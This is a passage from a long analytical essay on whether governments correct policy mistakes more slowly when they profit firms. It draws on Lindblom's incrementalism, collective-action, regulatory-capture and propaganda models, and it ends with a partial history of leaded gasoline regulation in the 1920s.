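# Asymmetric correction of policy mistakes when business profits are at stake

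## The claim and its source in Lindblom's work

Asymmetric correction is the hypothesis that governments correct a policy mistake quickly when it costs firms money and slowly when it earns them money. Suppose a town council bans delivery vans from a street before noon, wrongly expecting less congestion, and lets the restaurants there run their kitchen fans all night, wrongly expecting that nobody will hear them. The shopkeepers lose sales on the first morning, know why, and complain at the town hall by the end of the week. The neighbours sleep a little worse, and some of them blame the traffic. When one finally complains, the restaurant owners explain what quieter fans would cost. The van rule might last a month and the fan rule ten years, even though the council was equally wrong about both.

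The hypothesis combines two ideas from Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), an economist and political scientist at Yale University. In 1959 he defended "muddling through", or making policy in small steps and fixing mistakes along the way. In 1977 he argued that business holds a privileged position among those who correct these mistakes. Anyone who expects governments to handle an uncertain technology such as AI by trial and error relies on the first idea. The second is a reason to doubt that trial and error catches all kinds of mistakes equally well.

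### Muddling through and mutual adjustment

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, began with an administrator who must make policy on inflation. In theory, this official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, list all possible policies, and choose the one that achieves the most. Lindblom called this the root method and thought that nobody could carry it out on a complex problem. His example, in the section *Non-Comprehensive Analysis (4b)*, is a soil bank, a scheme that pays farmers to leave land idle. Its designer cannot foresee how a change in farm incomes will affect migration into the cities, or how that migration will affect family ties, social security and city budgets, let alone how the scheme will affect crop prices abroad. So officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, ignore many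 of the consequences, choose, and look again later. Lindblom called this muddling through, or disjointed incrementalism. It combines small steps, trial and error and limited analysis, with later steps fixing the mistakes of earlier ones. The political scientist Edward Woodhouse later refined it as "intelligent trial and error".

Lindblom expected policy-makers to make mistakes. In the section headed *Succession of Comparisons (5b)*, he wrote that policy is "made and re-made endlessly", and that a wise policy-maker expects each step to achieve only part of what he hopes and to have unwanted effects. He gave four reasons why small steps avoid serious lasting mistakes. The policy-maker learns from past steps what similar steps will do, needs no predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, can test his earlier predictions with each new step, and can often remedy a past error fairly quickly, or at least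 more quickly than if the steps were large and far apart.

That fourth reason is modest, since it only compares small steps with big ones and doesn't specify a speed. But the method depends heavily on it, because an official can justify deliberately ignoring a consequence only if somebody will notice it and a later step will deal with it.

Lindblom expected other people to notice most of a policymaker's mistakes. He called the process mutual adjustment, in which policy results from many semi-independent parties bargaining with, persuading and reacting to one another, with no central planner. "Almost every interest has its watchdog", he wrote in the section headed *Relevance as Well as Realism*, and a watchdog can either redress the damage another agency has done or prevent it. He admitted that some watchdogs lack power, and that one agency might destroy something of value before another could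 act to protect it, or despite the other's efforts.

Two years later, Lindblom (1961) described a case in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* in which the President and some advisers agree on a large highway programme to aid defence and economic development and to reduce congestion. They ignore its effects on toll-road profits, road deaths, people's homes and churchgoing. Toll-road authorities and the states speak up when the plan reaches Congress, if not before. Other groups wait for the congressional debate, or for the officials who carry the programme out. Years afterwards, churchmen realise that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, perhaps without ever connecting the lower attendance with the highways. Lindblom held that such a system can be rational as a whole, provided that someone in it attends to each value that others neglect. He accepted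 that a decade might pass before anyone acted on a neglected value.

After a ten-year wait, a church can recover most of what it has lost through later effort. The harm is more lasting when the neglected value is the health of children who live beside the road, since they have grown up by the time the repair arrives. Churches can also win back attendance without knowing why it fell, whereas nobody can remove a pollutant without first identifying it. The order in which the parties appear in Lindblom's own example is also suggestive, since the toll-road authorities, with revenue at stake, are among the first to arrive and the churches come last.

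Lindblom attached no significance to that order in 1961. He supposed that policy would respond more to values that many people share or that some hold intensely, and he attributed much of the remaining variation in influence to accidents of strategic position. An asymmetry requires some party that is strong nearly everywhere, but if unequal influence is accidental, the errors that persist should hurt different groups in different cases.

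### The privileged position of business

*Politics and Markets* (1977) identified business as such a party. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the argument. A government's survival depends on jobs, prices and growth, and in a market economy firms make most of the decisions that produce them. The government cannot order a firm to invest; it can only offer inducements. Officials who understand this defer to business without being bribed or threatened and without especially admiring businessmen, often before any firm has asked. Firms also have more money than other groups, organisations that already exist, and easier access to officials. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. He ranked it as the most important veto power in democratic politics, strong enough to obstruct policy on pollution, energy shortages and the distribution of income. He did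 not think that firms always win, but he wrote that they "get a great deal" and that when they do not get enough, recession or stagnation follows.

### Why small steps stall: the 1979 article

Lindblom brought the two lines of thought together in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). Critics had come to blame incremental policy-making for governments' failure to deal with large problems. He answered that a quick series of small changes can transform a situation sooner than a rare large reform, and that small changes can come quickly because they provoke less opposition. *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, a Social Science Works essay with an interview that Lindblom gave in 2000, similarly argues against critics who confused incrementalism with conservatism that a preference for marginal changes does not determine their pace or direction.

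In his 1979 article, Lindblom attributed slow policy change to a structure of veto powers that makes even small steps difficult and too infrequent. A veto point is a place in the policy process where one party can stop or delay a change, such as a committee, a court or one house of a legislature. Lindblom also counted the property rights of business as veto powers, including rights in information that regulators need.

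The article mentions information rights only briefly, but they deserve more attention. A regulator who wants to know how a product affects its users may find that the manufacturer has the data and a legal right to withhold it. The regulator then has nothing to act on, even without any lobbying or legislative vote. One of Lindblom's four reasons from 1959 was that each step tests the predictions behind the previous one, but officials can't run that test if they can't see the results. Firms have good reason to disclose their losses under a mistaken rule, but they have reason to withhold data when they profit from a mistaken permission.

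Veto powers alone would not produce an asymmetry, however, because they protect whatever policy is already in place. A rule that costs firms money can be as entrenched as a permission that earns them money, since a union, an environmental group or a court can block the rule's repeal. Asymmetric correction also requires Lindblom's 1977 argument that officials are eager to relieve business of burdens and reluctant to impose them. On that argument, a firm seeking repeal gets help in passing the veto points, while a citizens' group seeking regulation does not. How much help the firm gets is an empirical question, and Lindblom did not measure it.

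In the 1979 article, Lindblom also described limits to mutual adjustment. On ordinary issues, he found it active but lopsided, because groups take part on very unequal terms. He found it weak or absent on what he called grand issues, which concern the basic structure of economic and political life. His examples were the distribution of income and wealth, the distribution of political power, and corporate prerogatives, meaning decisions that firms may make on their own authority. He thought that opinion on these matters was highly uniform, and that indoctrination had much to do with it. Blokland notes that Lindblom had already observed in 1977 that many people grow up judging new policies by whether they fit such institutions, and never question the institutions themselves.

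A single mistake can involve both levels. Suppose a solvent turns out to damage factory workers' nerves. How much of it a factory may release into the air is an ordinary issue, and unions, doctors and insurers can all press for a lower limit. Whether a company may sell a new solvent before anyone outside the company has tested it is much closer to a corporate prerogative. If Lindblom was right, the limit would be lowered late and companies could still sell new solvents without outside testing, so the same process would start again with the next solvent.

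Lindblom still did not advocate central control. To critics who complained that mutual adjustment treats weak groups unfairly, he replied that a central authority may be no fairer. It too has to weigh conflicting interests, and the inequalities that distort bargaining can also distort its judgement. He had made a version of this argument in 1961, when he pointed out that central coordinators also have to weight interests partly arbitrarily. His 1977 thesis, if anything, strengthens the reply, because a president or a planning ministry in a market economy answers for unemployment more directly than a local inspector does, and so has more reason to defer to the firms that employ people. Slow correction of profitable mistakes would therefore not prove that central planners would correct them faster.

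Lindblom proposed a way around the business veto. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a critique written at the RAND Corporation, describes the proposal as buying out the opposition. The government would guarantee profits and in return gain control over corporate decisions, as it already did with defence contractors. McNaugher agreed that such firms accept close supervision, but pointed out that many of them have no other customer. Suppliers that could sell elsewhere were leaving the defence market, partly because of the paperwork. When the Atomic Energy Commission offered firms assured profits to build experimental nuclear plants, without extensive oversight, few accepted, and those that did showed limited enthusiasm. McNaugher concluded that firms with ordinary customers would demand a high price for their autonomy, and that the government would also have to pay for a large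 bureaucracy to supervise them. McNaugher also noted that many businessmen would say agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration already regulated them severely, so "veto" is too strong a word for a power that does not block all regulation.

### An inference, and the terms it needs

The claim that governments correct mistakes at different speeds depending on who profits is an inference from Lindblom's work; he does not state it in these texts. In rough outline, a mistake gets repaired when some party notices it and has the power to force a revision. Firms are the strongest party, and officials anticipate their needs. Firms therefore push for repair when a mistake costs them money and resist it when the mistake earns them money.

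The claim depends on several assumptions, each of which could be false. Firms have to be more or less united, yet one firm's profit is often another's loss. An insurer pays for the injuries that a manufacturer causes, and a rival may sell the safer product. The other watchdogs also have to be too weak to compensate. Finally, what is true of business in general may not be true of a single industry. Lindblom's 1977 argument is that governments depend on investment and employment across the whole economy. A small industry whose closure would eliminate few jobs has little of that privilege, and if it still manages to delay the correction of a mistake, the reason is probably its money, organisation or control of information.

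The word "mistake" also needs care, because Lindblom's own test for it will not work here. In the part of the 1959 article that includes *Non-Comprehensive Analysis (4b)*, Lindblom wrote that to show a policy is mistaken, one must argue that another policy is preferable, and that where people disagree about goals, the only practicable test is whether they can agree on the policy itself. By that test, a policy that a powerful industry defends may never clearly fail. Measuring whether bargaining corrects mistakes therefore requires a standard independent of the bargaining, and the obvious candidate is later evidence of the policy's effects.

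On that basis, a policy mistake, as judged by later evidence, is a burdening error if its continuation costs firms money and a profitable error if its continuation earns them money. A decision to leave something unregulated counts as a policy, so a profitable error may consist of doing nothing for a long time. If a mistake enriches some firms at the expense of others, the label depends on which firms are meant.

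The correction lag is the time from the first credible evidence of a mistake to an effective repair. If the evidence appears in year 3, the legislature acts in year 8 and the new rule takes hold in year 10, the lag is seven years. It is measured from the first evidence rather than from the start of the policy because nobody can correct a mistake before there is some sign of it, and it continues after a repair is announced until the repair takes effect. The stages in between form the correction loop, which consists of noticing harm, tracing its cause, reaching the agenda, deciding and enforcing. The hypothesis is that profitable errors have longer correction lags on average than burdening errors when the harm is about as large and the evidence about as clear. Mistakes that nobody has yet repaired have only a minimum lag, which grows every year. A study confined to completed repairs would therefore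 leave out the slowest cases, most of which are profitable errors if the hypothesis is right.

This hypothesis is easily confused with another, that governments quickly lift burdens on firms whether or not the burdens were mistakes. Suppose ten rules cost firms money, later evidence shows that six were mistaken and four were sound, and the government repeals all ten within two years. Someone who looks only at the six will see rapid correction. But the government acted because firms complained equally loudly about all ten, not because it learned which rules were wrong. By repealing the four sound rules, it made four new mistakes that firms profit from.

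If the government had repealed the six and kept the four, muddling through would be working as Lindblom described it in 1959, at least where firms bear the cost, and the worry would be confined to mistakes that profit firms. If it repeals all ten, the speed of repeal is not evidence that it corrects mistakes well, even those that burden firms. A record of quick repeals is not enough to tell these situations apart, because it doesn't show what evidence the government had when it acted or what happened to costly rules that turned out to be right.

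## Why repair might take longer when a mistake is profitable

Suppose a factory is required to run an expensive filter that turns out to remove nothing, and is allowed to release a solvent vapour that turns out to damage its neighbours' nerves. The filter rule is a burdening error and the vapour permit is a profitable one. Although the same firm, regulator and legislature deal with both, the two mistakes could pass through the correction loop at very different speeds, and this mostly doesn't require anyone to behave badly.

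### Two mistakes in the correction loop

The factory sees the cost of the filter in the first month's electricity bill. Without the filter, vapour drifts over several hundred households, where people have a few more headaches and, years later, a tremor that a doctor may put down to age. The first credible evidence of harm may be in the company's own medical files, which the regulator has no right to open. Many agencies also wait for complaints to find their mistakes, a practice Prendergast analysed in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003). But people who gain from an official's error have no reason to report it. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* gives the example of a guilty suspect, who will not complain that the police failed to arrest him. Similarly, a factory has no reason to report that its permit is too generous. Prendergast advised agencies to look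 harder where complaints are unusually scarce.

The firm can easily trace the cause by measuring the air on both sides of the filter, which takes an afternoon. The neighbours have to show that the solvent caused the tremors, rather than age, alcohol or another factory. They need exposure records, a comparison group and perhaps years of follow-up, but the best exposure records belong to the firm, which would lose its permit if they proved their case.

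Next, somebody has to get the matter onto a crowded agenda. The firm probably employs someone who knows which official to ring, while the neighbours must first find one another.

When officials decide, the firm can tell them exactly what the filter costs, and hardly anyone except the filter's manufacturer will defend it. But the firm will resist a stricter limit on the vapour at every veto point, and if Lindblom was right about the privileged position of business, officials will worry about the factory's jobs before the firm mentions them.

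Enforcement differs too. Once the filter rule ends, the firm switches the filter off the same day. A lower vapour limit requires new equipment, which the firm will want time to install, and then continued inspections, which the firm would rather avoid. Prendergast's study of the Los Angeles police suggests how complaints can weaken inspection. From 1998 the department investigated every complaint against its officers. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast concluded that officers were avoiding confrontations that might get them into trouble. Other things may have changed in Los Angeles in those years, and policing drug crime differs from inspecting factories, but an inspector who expects a formal complaint after every strict report has a similar reason to skip inspections.

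### Adding up the delays

The expected correction lag is the sum of the expected delays at the five stages, even if those delays depend on one another, as they probably do. The figures below are invented to illustrate the sum.

| Stage | Useless filter (years) | Harmful vapour (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing harm | 0 | 3 |
| Tracing its cause | 0 | 6 |
| Reaching the agenda | 0.5 | 4 |
| Deciding | 1 | 5 |
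| Enforcing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 20 |

If a reform had a one-in-five chance of passing each year, the expected wait for a decision would be five years. If that chance fell to one in ten, the expected wait would be ten years and the total would be 25. A case can also return to an earlier stage, for instance when a new study reopens the question of what caused the tremors, and repeating that stage adds to the total.

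If the legislature were perfectly impartial and decided both matters in one year, the lag for the vapour would fall from 20 years to 16, still eight times the lag for the filter. In this example most of the asymmetry arises before any official makes a decision, so rules against lobbying or bribery would leave most of it in place.

A difference in lags also changes the mix of policies in force. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, is that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

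L = λW

If six patients an hour arrive at a clinic and each stays half an hour, the clinic holds three patients on average. The same calculation applies to policy mistakes. A mistake enters the count when its correction lag begins and leaves it when the lag ends.

Suppose officials make two new errors of each kind every year, and correcting an error takes an average of 2 years if it burdens firms and 20 if it profits them. On average, 2 × 2 = 4 burdening errors and 2 × 20 = 40 profitable errors will be in force at any time. Someone who surveyed the law might conclude that its makers had favoured business. But the officials made mistakes at random, as often against firms as in their favour, and the imbalance came entirely from the difference in correction times.

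If every error takes exactly the average time to repair, the number of unrepaired burdening errors reaches four after two years and stops growing. The number of profitable errors grows by two a year until it reaches forty in year 20, so policy shifts in firms' favour for two decades and then stays tilted towards them. If nobody ever repairs some of the profitable errors, there is no finite average lag, and their number keeps rising. These totals don't reflect how serious each error is, and four grave errors can do more damage than forty small ones.

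### Who bears the cost of complaining

The work of the economist Mancur Olson offers a standard explanation for the long wait to reach the agenda. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) asks when people who share an interest will find it worthwhile to pay to pursue it. Suppose a rule costs three firms $10 million each, and a campaign against it costs $1 million. Any one of the firms would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Now suppose a permission costs ten million people $5 each. The total is larger, at $50 million, but no one will give up even an evening over $5, and each person would benefit from a successful campaign without joining it. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) adds that small groups can use selective incentives, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. He called the usual outcome the "exploitation of the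 great by the small".

The economist George Stigler gave a real example of the same pattern in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 for each American at the time. He thought that voters would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but learning about them took a voter more time and trouble than the knowledge was worth.

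In Olson's theory, how long a mistake takes to correct depends on how thinly its losses are spread. This usually favours firms, but not always. A mistaken rule that costs 200,000 corner shops a little each may stand for years, while a permission that lets one company ruin a large brewery's water will not. Harm to the public may also get attention quickly if the people harmed are already organised for another purpose, for example in a trade union or pensioners' association.

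### How honest studies can mislead a policymaker

Tracing a harm to its cause usually means weighing studies that disagree, and a firm can prolong this stage without falsifying anything. One way is through manufactured doubt, which is research or publicity that interested parties fund or select to make a harm look unproven. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this tactic, based on the tobacco industry's campaign of funding and promoting favourable research.

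In the model, scientists compare two courses of action. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better or a little worse than A. In the factory's case, A might mean leaving the vapour unrestricted and B restricting it, and a healthy neighbour would count as a success.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to, while those who favour A use A and produce no new evidence about B. All the scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers do no research. They start by giving B less than a 50 per cent chance of being better, and update on what they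 hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads everyone's results and forwards to the policymakers only the studies in which B happened to do badly. The propagandist does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

Forwarding only the misleading studies can be enough to turn policymakers away from the truth. Suppose twenty scientists all test B, with ten trials in each study and a true success rate of 55 per cent. By the paper's formulas, about 26 per cent of these honest studies will show B succeeding less than half the time, which gives the propagandist about five to forward each round. A typical scientist's report multiplies a policymaker's odds on B by about 1.22, while a typical misleading study multiplies them by about 0.54. A policymaker who gives B a 25 per cent chance and hears from ten of the scientists would move to about 71 per cent after one round. If the propagandist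 also forwards five misleading studies, the policymaker would instead fall to about 11 per cent. To move toward B on average despite the propagandist, a policymaker would have to hear from about sixteen of the twenty scientists.

In many settings that Weatherall and colleagues simulated, the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident in B while the policymakers became nearly certain of A. They averaged the results over a thousand runs for each setting, leaving out those in which the scientists settled on A, which were never more than a tenth of the runs.

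Bigger studies mislead far less often. At the same 55 per cent success rate, about 13 per cent of studies with 100 trials point the wrong way, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of those with 1,000 trials. A larger effect also makes misleading results rarer. More scientists may not help, because a policymaker who has time for only five of them still hears five, while the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from. A firm that does its own research can mislead most by running the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. The model also includes a journalist who, for fairness, reports one study on each side every round. This never made the policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting everything, and often made them reach the truth much more slowly.

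The correction lag depends on two opposing effects. Each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policymaker's belief in B by a number above one, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by a number below one. If the product of these numbers is above one, selection delays recognition of the harm but can't prevent it. If the product is below one, the policymaker gets further from the truth for as long as the debate goes on, so the lag has no limit until something else changes, such as the size of the studies. Earlier work on such networks had found that slow agreement often helps scientists, because they are less likely to settle early on a mistake, but here it can hurt the policymakers who listen to them.

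The policymakers in the model are somewhat naive, since they treat the forwarded studies as a fair sample and may count one study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less effect, especially on policymakers who heard from many scientists, but the pattern remained. A policymaker who knew about the selection could also adjust for it, but Weatherall and colleagues warn that some seemingly sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

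The propagandist also doesn't have to be a firm. A campaign group could forward only the studies that find harm in a harmless product, and so produce a false positive (regulation of a risk that proves unreal). The model doesn't link this selection of studies to profit, but a firm that earns money from a mistake can afford to pay for it year after year. The firm could use the same method against a sound rule that costs it money.

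### Why a policy can outlast the case for it

Even if evidence convinces everyone of a reform's total effects, the reform may still lose a vote. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with an example, scaled here to 100 voters. A tariff cut would help one industry, which employs 40 of them, and hurt another, which employs the other 60. Each of the 40 would gain 0.2 units of income. Of the 60, 20 would move to the growing industry and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 would lose 0.2. So 60 people would gain. But no one in the shrinking industry knows which 20 will move. Each worker there has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2. That is an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote against the tariff cut.

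Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will regret. In the second example, ten voters work in the favoured industry and 90 in the other. Of those 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. A worker who doesn't know which group he will be in expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes in favour, and 70 people later regret it.

Adopting a bad reform is easier to correct than rejecting a good one. The 70 now know who they are and can vote to reverse the reform, but the voters who turned down the good reform have learned nothing and will turn it down again. This can happen even if nobody is irrational or averse to risk, as long as the system counts supporters without weighing how strongly each of them feels. The winners can't solve the problem just by promising to compensate the losers, because a majority may break that promise once the reform is in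 place.

On this theory, legislatures correct mistaken reforms sooner than mistaken refusals to reform. If a new rule costs too much, that soon becomes clear, but a legislature that has rejected a limit on the vapour doesn't find out how cheaply firms could have met it. Allowing the vapour does produce another kind of evidence, though, in the neighbours' health.

The historical cases in the paper fit poorly with the hypothesis of asymmetric correction. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, governments opened trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the open policy. The old restrictions had been a burdening error for many of those firms, yet the firms hadn't complained. A firm soon notices a cost to its existing business but may never notice the profits it would have made in a business it hasn't entered, so such burdening errors could last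 a long time.

Boettke, Leeson and Coyne argue in *Does the Market Self-Correct?* that overly pessimistic errors like these persist in politics but that entrepreneurs correct them in markets. An entrepreneur can try what others wrongly rejected and keep the profit, but someone who suspects that voters have wrongly rejected a policy cannot try it alone.

A later comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), pointed out that uncertainty can also help a reform last. Once the reform is in place, people who would have voted against it if they had known their own prospects may move into the activities it favours and then vote to keep it.

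Firms adapt in the same way, and Coate and Morris built a theory on this in *Policy Persistence* (1995), a working paper that preceded the journal version (1999). They objected to the usual explanation that interest groups keep bad policies alive. An industry strong enough to keep a subsidy should have been strong enough to obtain one in the first place, so the earlier decision to grant it doesn't explain why it persists. Something has to change after the policy begins, and they argued that the change is that firms invest in order to benefit from the policy.

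Their model has one firm, two lines of business, a cost of moving between them, and an official who cares about total wealth and political contributions. In an illustrative version, the firm earns 10 in its present business. In the other business it would earn 14 with a certain permission and 7 without it, and moving in either direction costs 2. When the firm uses the permission, the public loses 10. The official will grant the permission in return for a contribution equal to the total wealth it destroys.

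Before the firm has moved, the permission is worth 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 to it. Granting the permission would lower total wealth by 8, which is more than the firm would pay, so the official refuses. Now suppose an earlier government granted the permission and the firm has already moved. If the firm lost the permission, it would return to its old business and earn 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 14, so keeping the permission is worth 6 to it. Keeping the permission lowers total wealth by only 4, because ending it would mean paying for another move. The firm pays the 4 and keeps the permission. In general, having moved raises the most the firm would pay by twice the cost of moving.

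Correction is expected to take longer when firms have invested more money in a policy. A permission is easiest to withdraw when it is new, but if its harm takes twenty years to appear, firms will have twenty years of investment to defend by the time anyone objects. The later the harm is noticed, the longer it then takes to decide what to do about it. Coate and Morris also found that governments may reject a policy with short-term benefits because they correctly expect it to become permanent.

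The same mechanism also applies to mistakes that cost businesses money. A firm that has already paid for a useless filter gains less from repeal than one that hasn't, and a company that built a plant to make the filters will fight to keep the rule. The model favours the firm because it assumes, following Olson, that the public is too scattered to lobby. Coate and Morris say their theory critically depends on this assumption. If citizens could make offers of their own, they would outbid the firm whenever a policy destroyed wealth. The model also leaves out voters who respond to a bad policy by electing someone harder to influence.

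### Why costly rules may last as well

Stigler's capture theory suggests that some rules that look like burdens on business will take a long time to correct. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He emphasised protection from new competitors. A licence requirement keeps newcomers out, whereas a cash subsidy attracts them and has to be shared with them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal licensing of trucking firms had a similar effect, as the number of licensed carriers fell even though the amount of freight they carried grew immensely.

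Stigler also looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, but they had less to fear from trucks where rail journeys were long. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits. Across 48 states, he found that limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and where more roads had a good surface. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck serving one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck serving two or more and therefore competing with the railroad.

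Those limits cost truckers money and earned money for railroads, and many other rules divide firms in this way. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the chemical company DuPont encourages new environmental rules that raise its rivals' costs. The firms that suffer most from such a rule may not exist yet, so they can't lobby against it. Capture theory therefore predicts that a mistaken rule will be corrected quickly only if it burdens incumbents without also shielding them from competitors.

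Some critics have found Stigler's "as a rule" too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a narrower criticism in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. He writes that industries often resist new regulation, but once it exists they learn to work with it and resist further change. In 1970–71 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in freight transport. Truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing rules, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain from the change barely lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, then Republican leader in the House, killed the plan because his members were frightened of the truckers. A few years later, as president, Ford made deregulation a priority, and within about five years the committee's whole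 programme had become law. Peltzman argues that inflation and the cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads had made the old system politically unsustainable. So a correction can be blocked at the decision stage for years and then go through because of events that have little to do with evidence about the policy.

Even an official with no interest in pleasing firms may keep a useless rule. Warren and Wilkening (2010), in *Regulatory Fog*, model a regulator who cares only about public welfare but can't see whether a rule is still needed while it is in force, because good and bad firms behave alike under it. Suppose that a danger has a one-in-ten chance each year of disappearing and, once gone, the same chance of returning. The rule costs 0.4 a year and the danger, if uncontrolled, costs 1. A regulator who could always observe whether the danger was present last year would lift the rule after ten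 years on average. A regulator who can't observe this knows only that the chance of danger is falling towards 50 per cent. The expected harm therefore never falls below 0.5, which is more than the rule costs, so a regulator who considers only the coming year will never lift it. One who also values finding out whether the danger is still there might lift it.

Warren and Wilkening think this explains the timing of airline deregulation in 1978 better than lobbying alone. The Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over flights within a single state. Fares between San Francisco and Los Angeles were less than half those between Boston and Washington, a comparable distance, and there was no sign that the California flights were more dangerous or more delayed. Congress held a day of hearings on the comparison in 1975.

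In their model, people discover a mistaken permission within one period because everyone sees the pollution, whereas a mistaken rule hides the evidence against it. Mistakes that burden business would then last longer than those that profit it, the opposite of the hypothesis. This is plausible for chimney smoke, but much less so for a vapour whose effects take decades to appear and look like ordinary ageing.

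Blame avoidance leads to a similar prediction. An official who permits a drug that kills fifty patients can expect to face an inquiry and the patients' grieving families. An official who delays a drug that would have saved five hundred will probably hear from few families, since most will never know the drug would have helped. If officials fear the first kind of mistake more, they will tighten rules quickly after a visible disaster and loosen them slowly, whatever the firms say.

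Fear of criticism can also push officials the other way. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, considers a regulator who sets prices for an electricity company and wants to look competent. The company knows its own costs, so it protests in public if the price is too low and stays quiet if it is too high. Regulators who doubt their own judgement therefore lean towards generosity, even without a bribe. Leaver tested this on American state utility commissions. Longer terms in office should make regulators more generous if firms bribe them, because a regulator who stays longer is cheaper to bribe, but less generous if they fear criticism, because a regulator with a secure job has less to fear from a protest. When costs were falling, and a review would probably have meant lower prices, commissions with longer terms were more likely to start one. A six-year term, compared with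 a five-year term, was associated with an increase in the chance of a review of about 12 percentage points at the bottom of the range of operating expenses, and about 6 points on average. The results fit fear of criticism and contradict the bribery account, at least for this industry.

An official who wants to avoid blame will be lenient or strict depending on who can see a mistake and complain about it. After a plane crash, the victims are identifiable and the cause gets immediate attention, so even a profitable mistake may be corrected within months. When harm is slow and scattered and only the firm has the data, the loudest complaints come from the firm, and the same official has a strong reason to leave the permission in place. Evidence from both kinds of harm would help explain any delay in correcting profitable mistakes. If they outlast those that burden business even after sudden,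 visible disasters, deference to business is a likely cause, but if the gap appears only for slow and uncertain harms, much of it may come from the difficulty of noticing and tracing them.

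## Leaded gasoline: a ban lifted within two years and a permission that lasted decades

For most of the twentieth century, oil companies added tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engine knock, the rattle that drivers hear when fuel burns too abruptly. New York City banned the additive in 1924, five days after a death brought it to public notice. About fifteen months later, a federal committee found no good reason to prohibit it. Car exhaust then spread lead through American cities for decades, and it took refiners until 1986 to remove nearly all of it from gasoline.

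### From the first warning to the bans

In December 1921, a General Motors (GM) team under Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline prevented knocking, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful engines. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that treating a gallon cost a penny and that Midgley expected GM to earn about $36 million a year from the additive.

The first warnings came before the fuel went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to an assistant surgeon general at the US Public Health Service that the additive could be a serious menace to public health. Several people had already suffered lead poisoning while making it, and he thought lead dust would probably hang close to the ground on busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found that the official wanted experiments, but the head of the division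 that would have done them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General wrote to the chemical company DuPont in December. Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. GM started selling leaded gasoline in February 1923, while Midgley was taking time off to recover from lead poisoning.

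GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The first contract, from September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. By August, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. Ethyl asked that month for the right to approve the manuscripts as well and got it, which allowed it to block publication of the government's research on its product.

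Kovarik (1993), in *The Ethyl Controversy*, counts 17 worker deaths in three companies' plants between 1923 and 1925: nine at DuPont, six at Standard Oil and two at GM. Seven men had died at DuPont and GM by the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. A local newspaper editor near DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, later explained that the company suppressed such news. The *New York Times* eventually uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at the plant.

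Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, was just across the harbour from the New York newspapers. Ernest Oelgert, who worked there, died in a straitjacket in a New York hospital on Saturday 25 October 1924, and by Monday the story was on front pages. Seven earlier deaths had gone unreported and had not led to a ban. By Thursday, four more men had died and New York City's Board of Health had banned the sale of leaded gasoline. A newspaper report transcribed in *Gasoline Additive Kills Standard Oil Scientists, Nov. 5, 1924* (2024) adds that the board also made it a misdemeanour to use the fuel in a car in the city.

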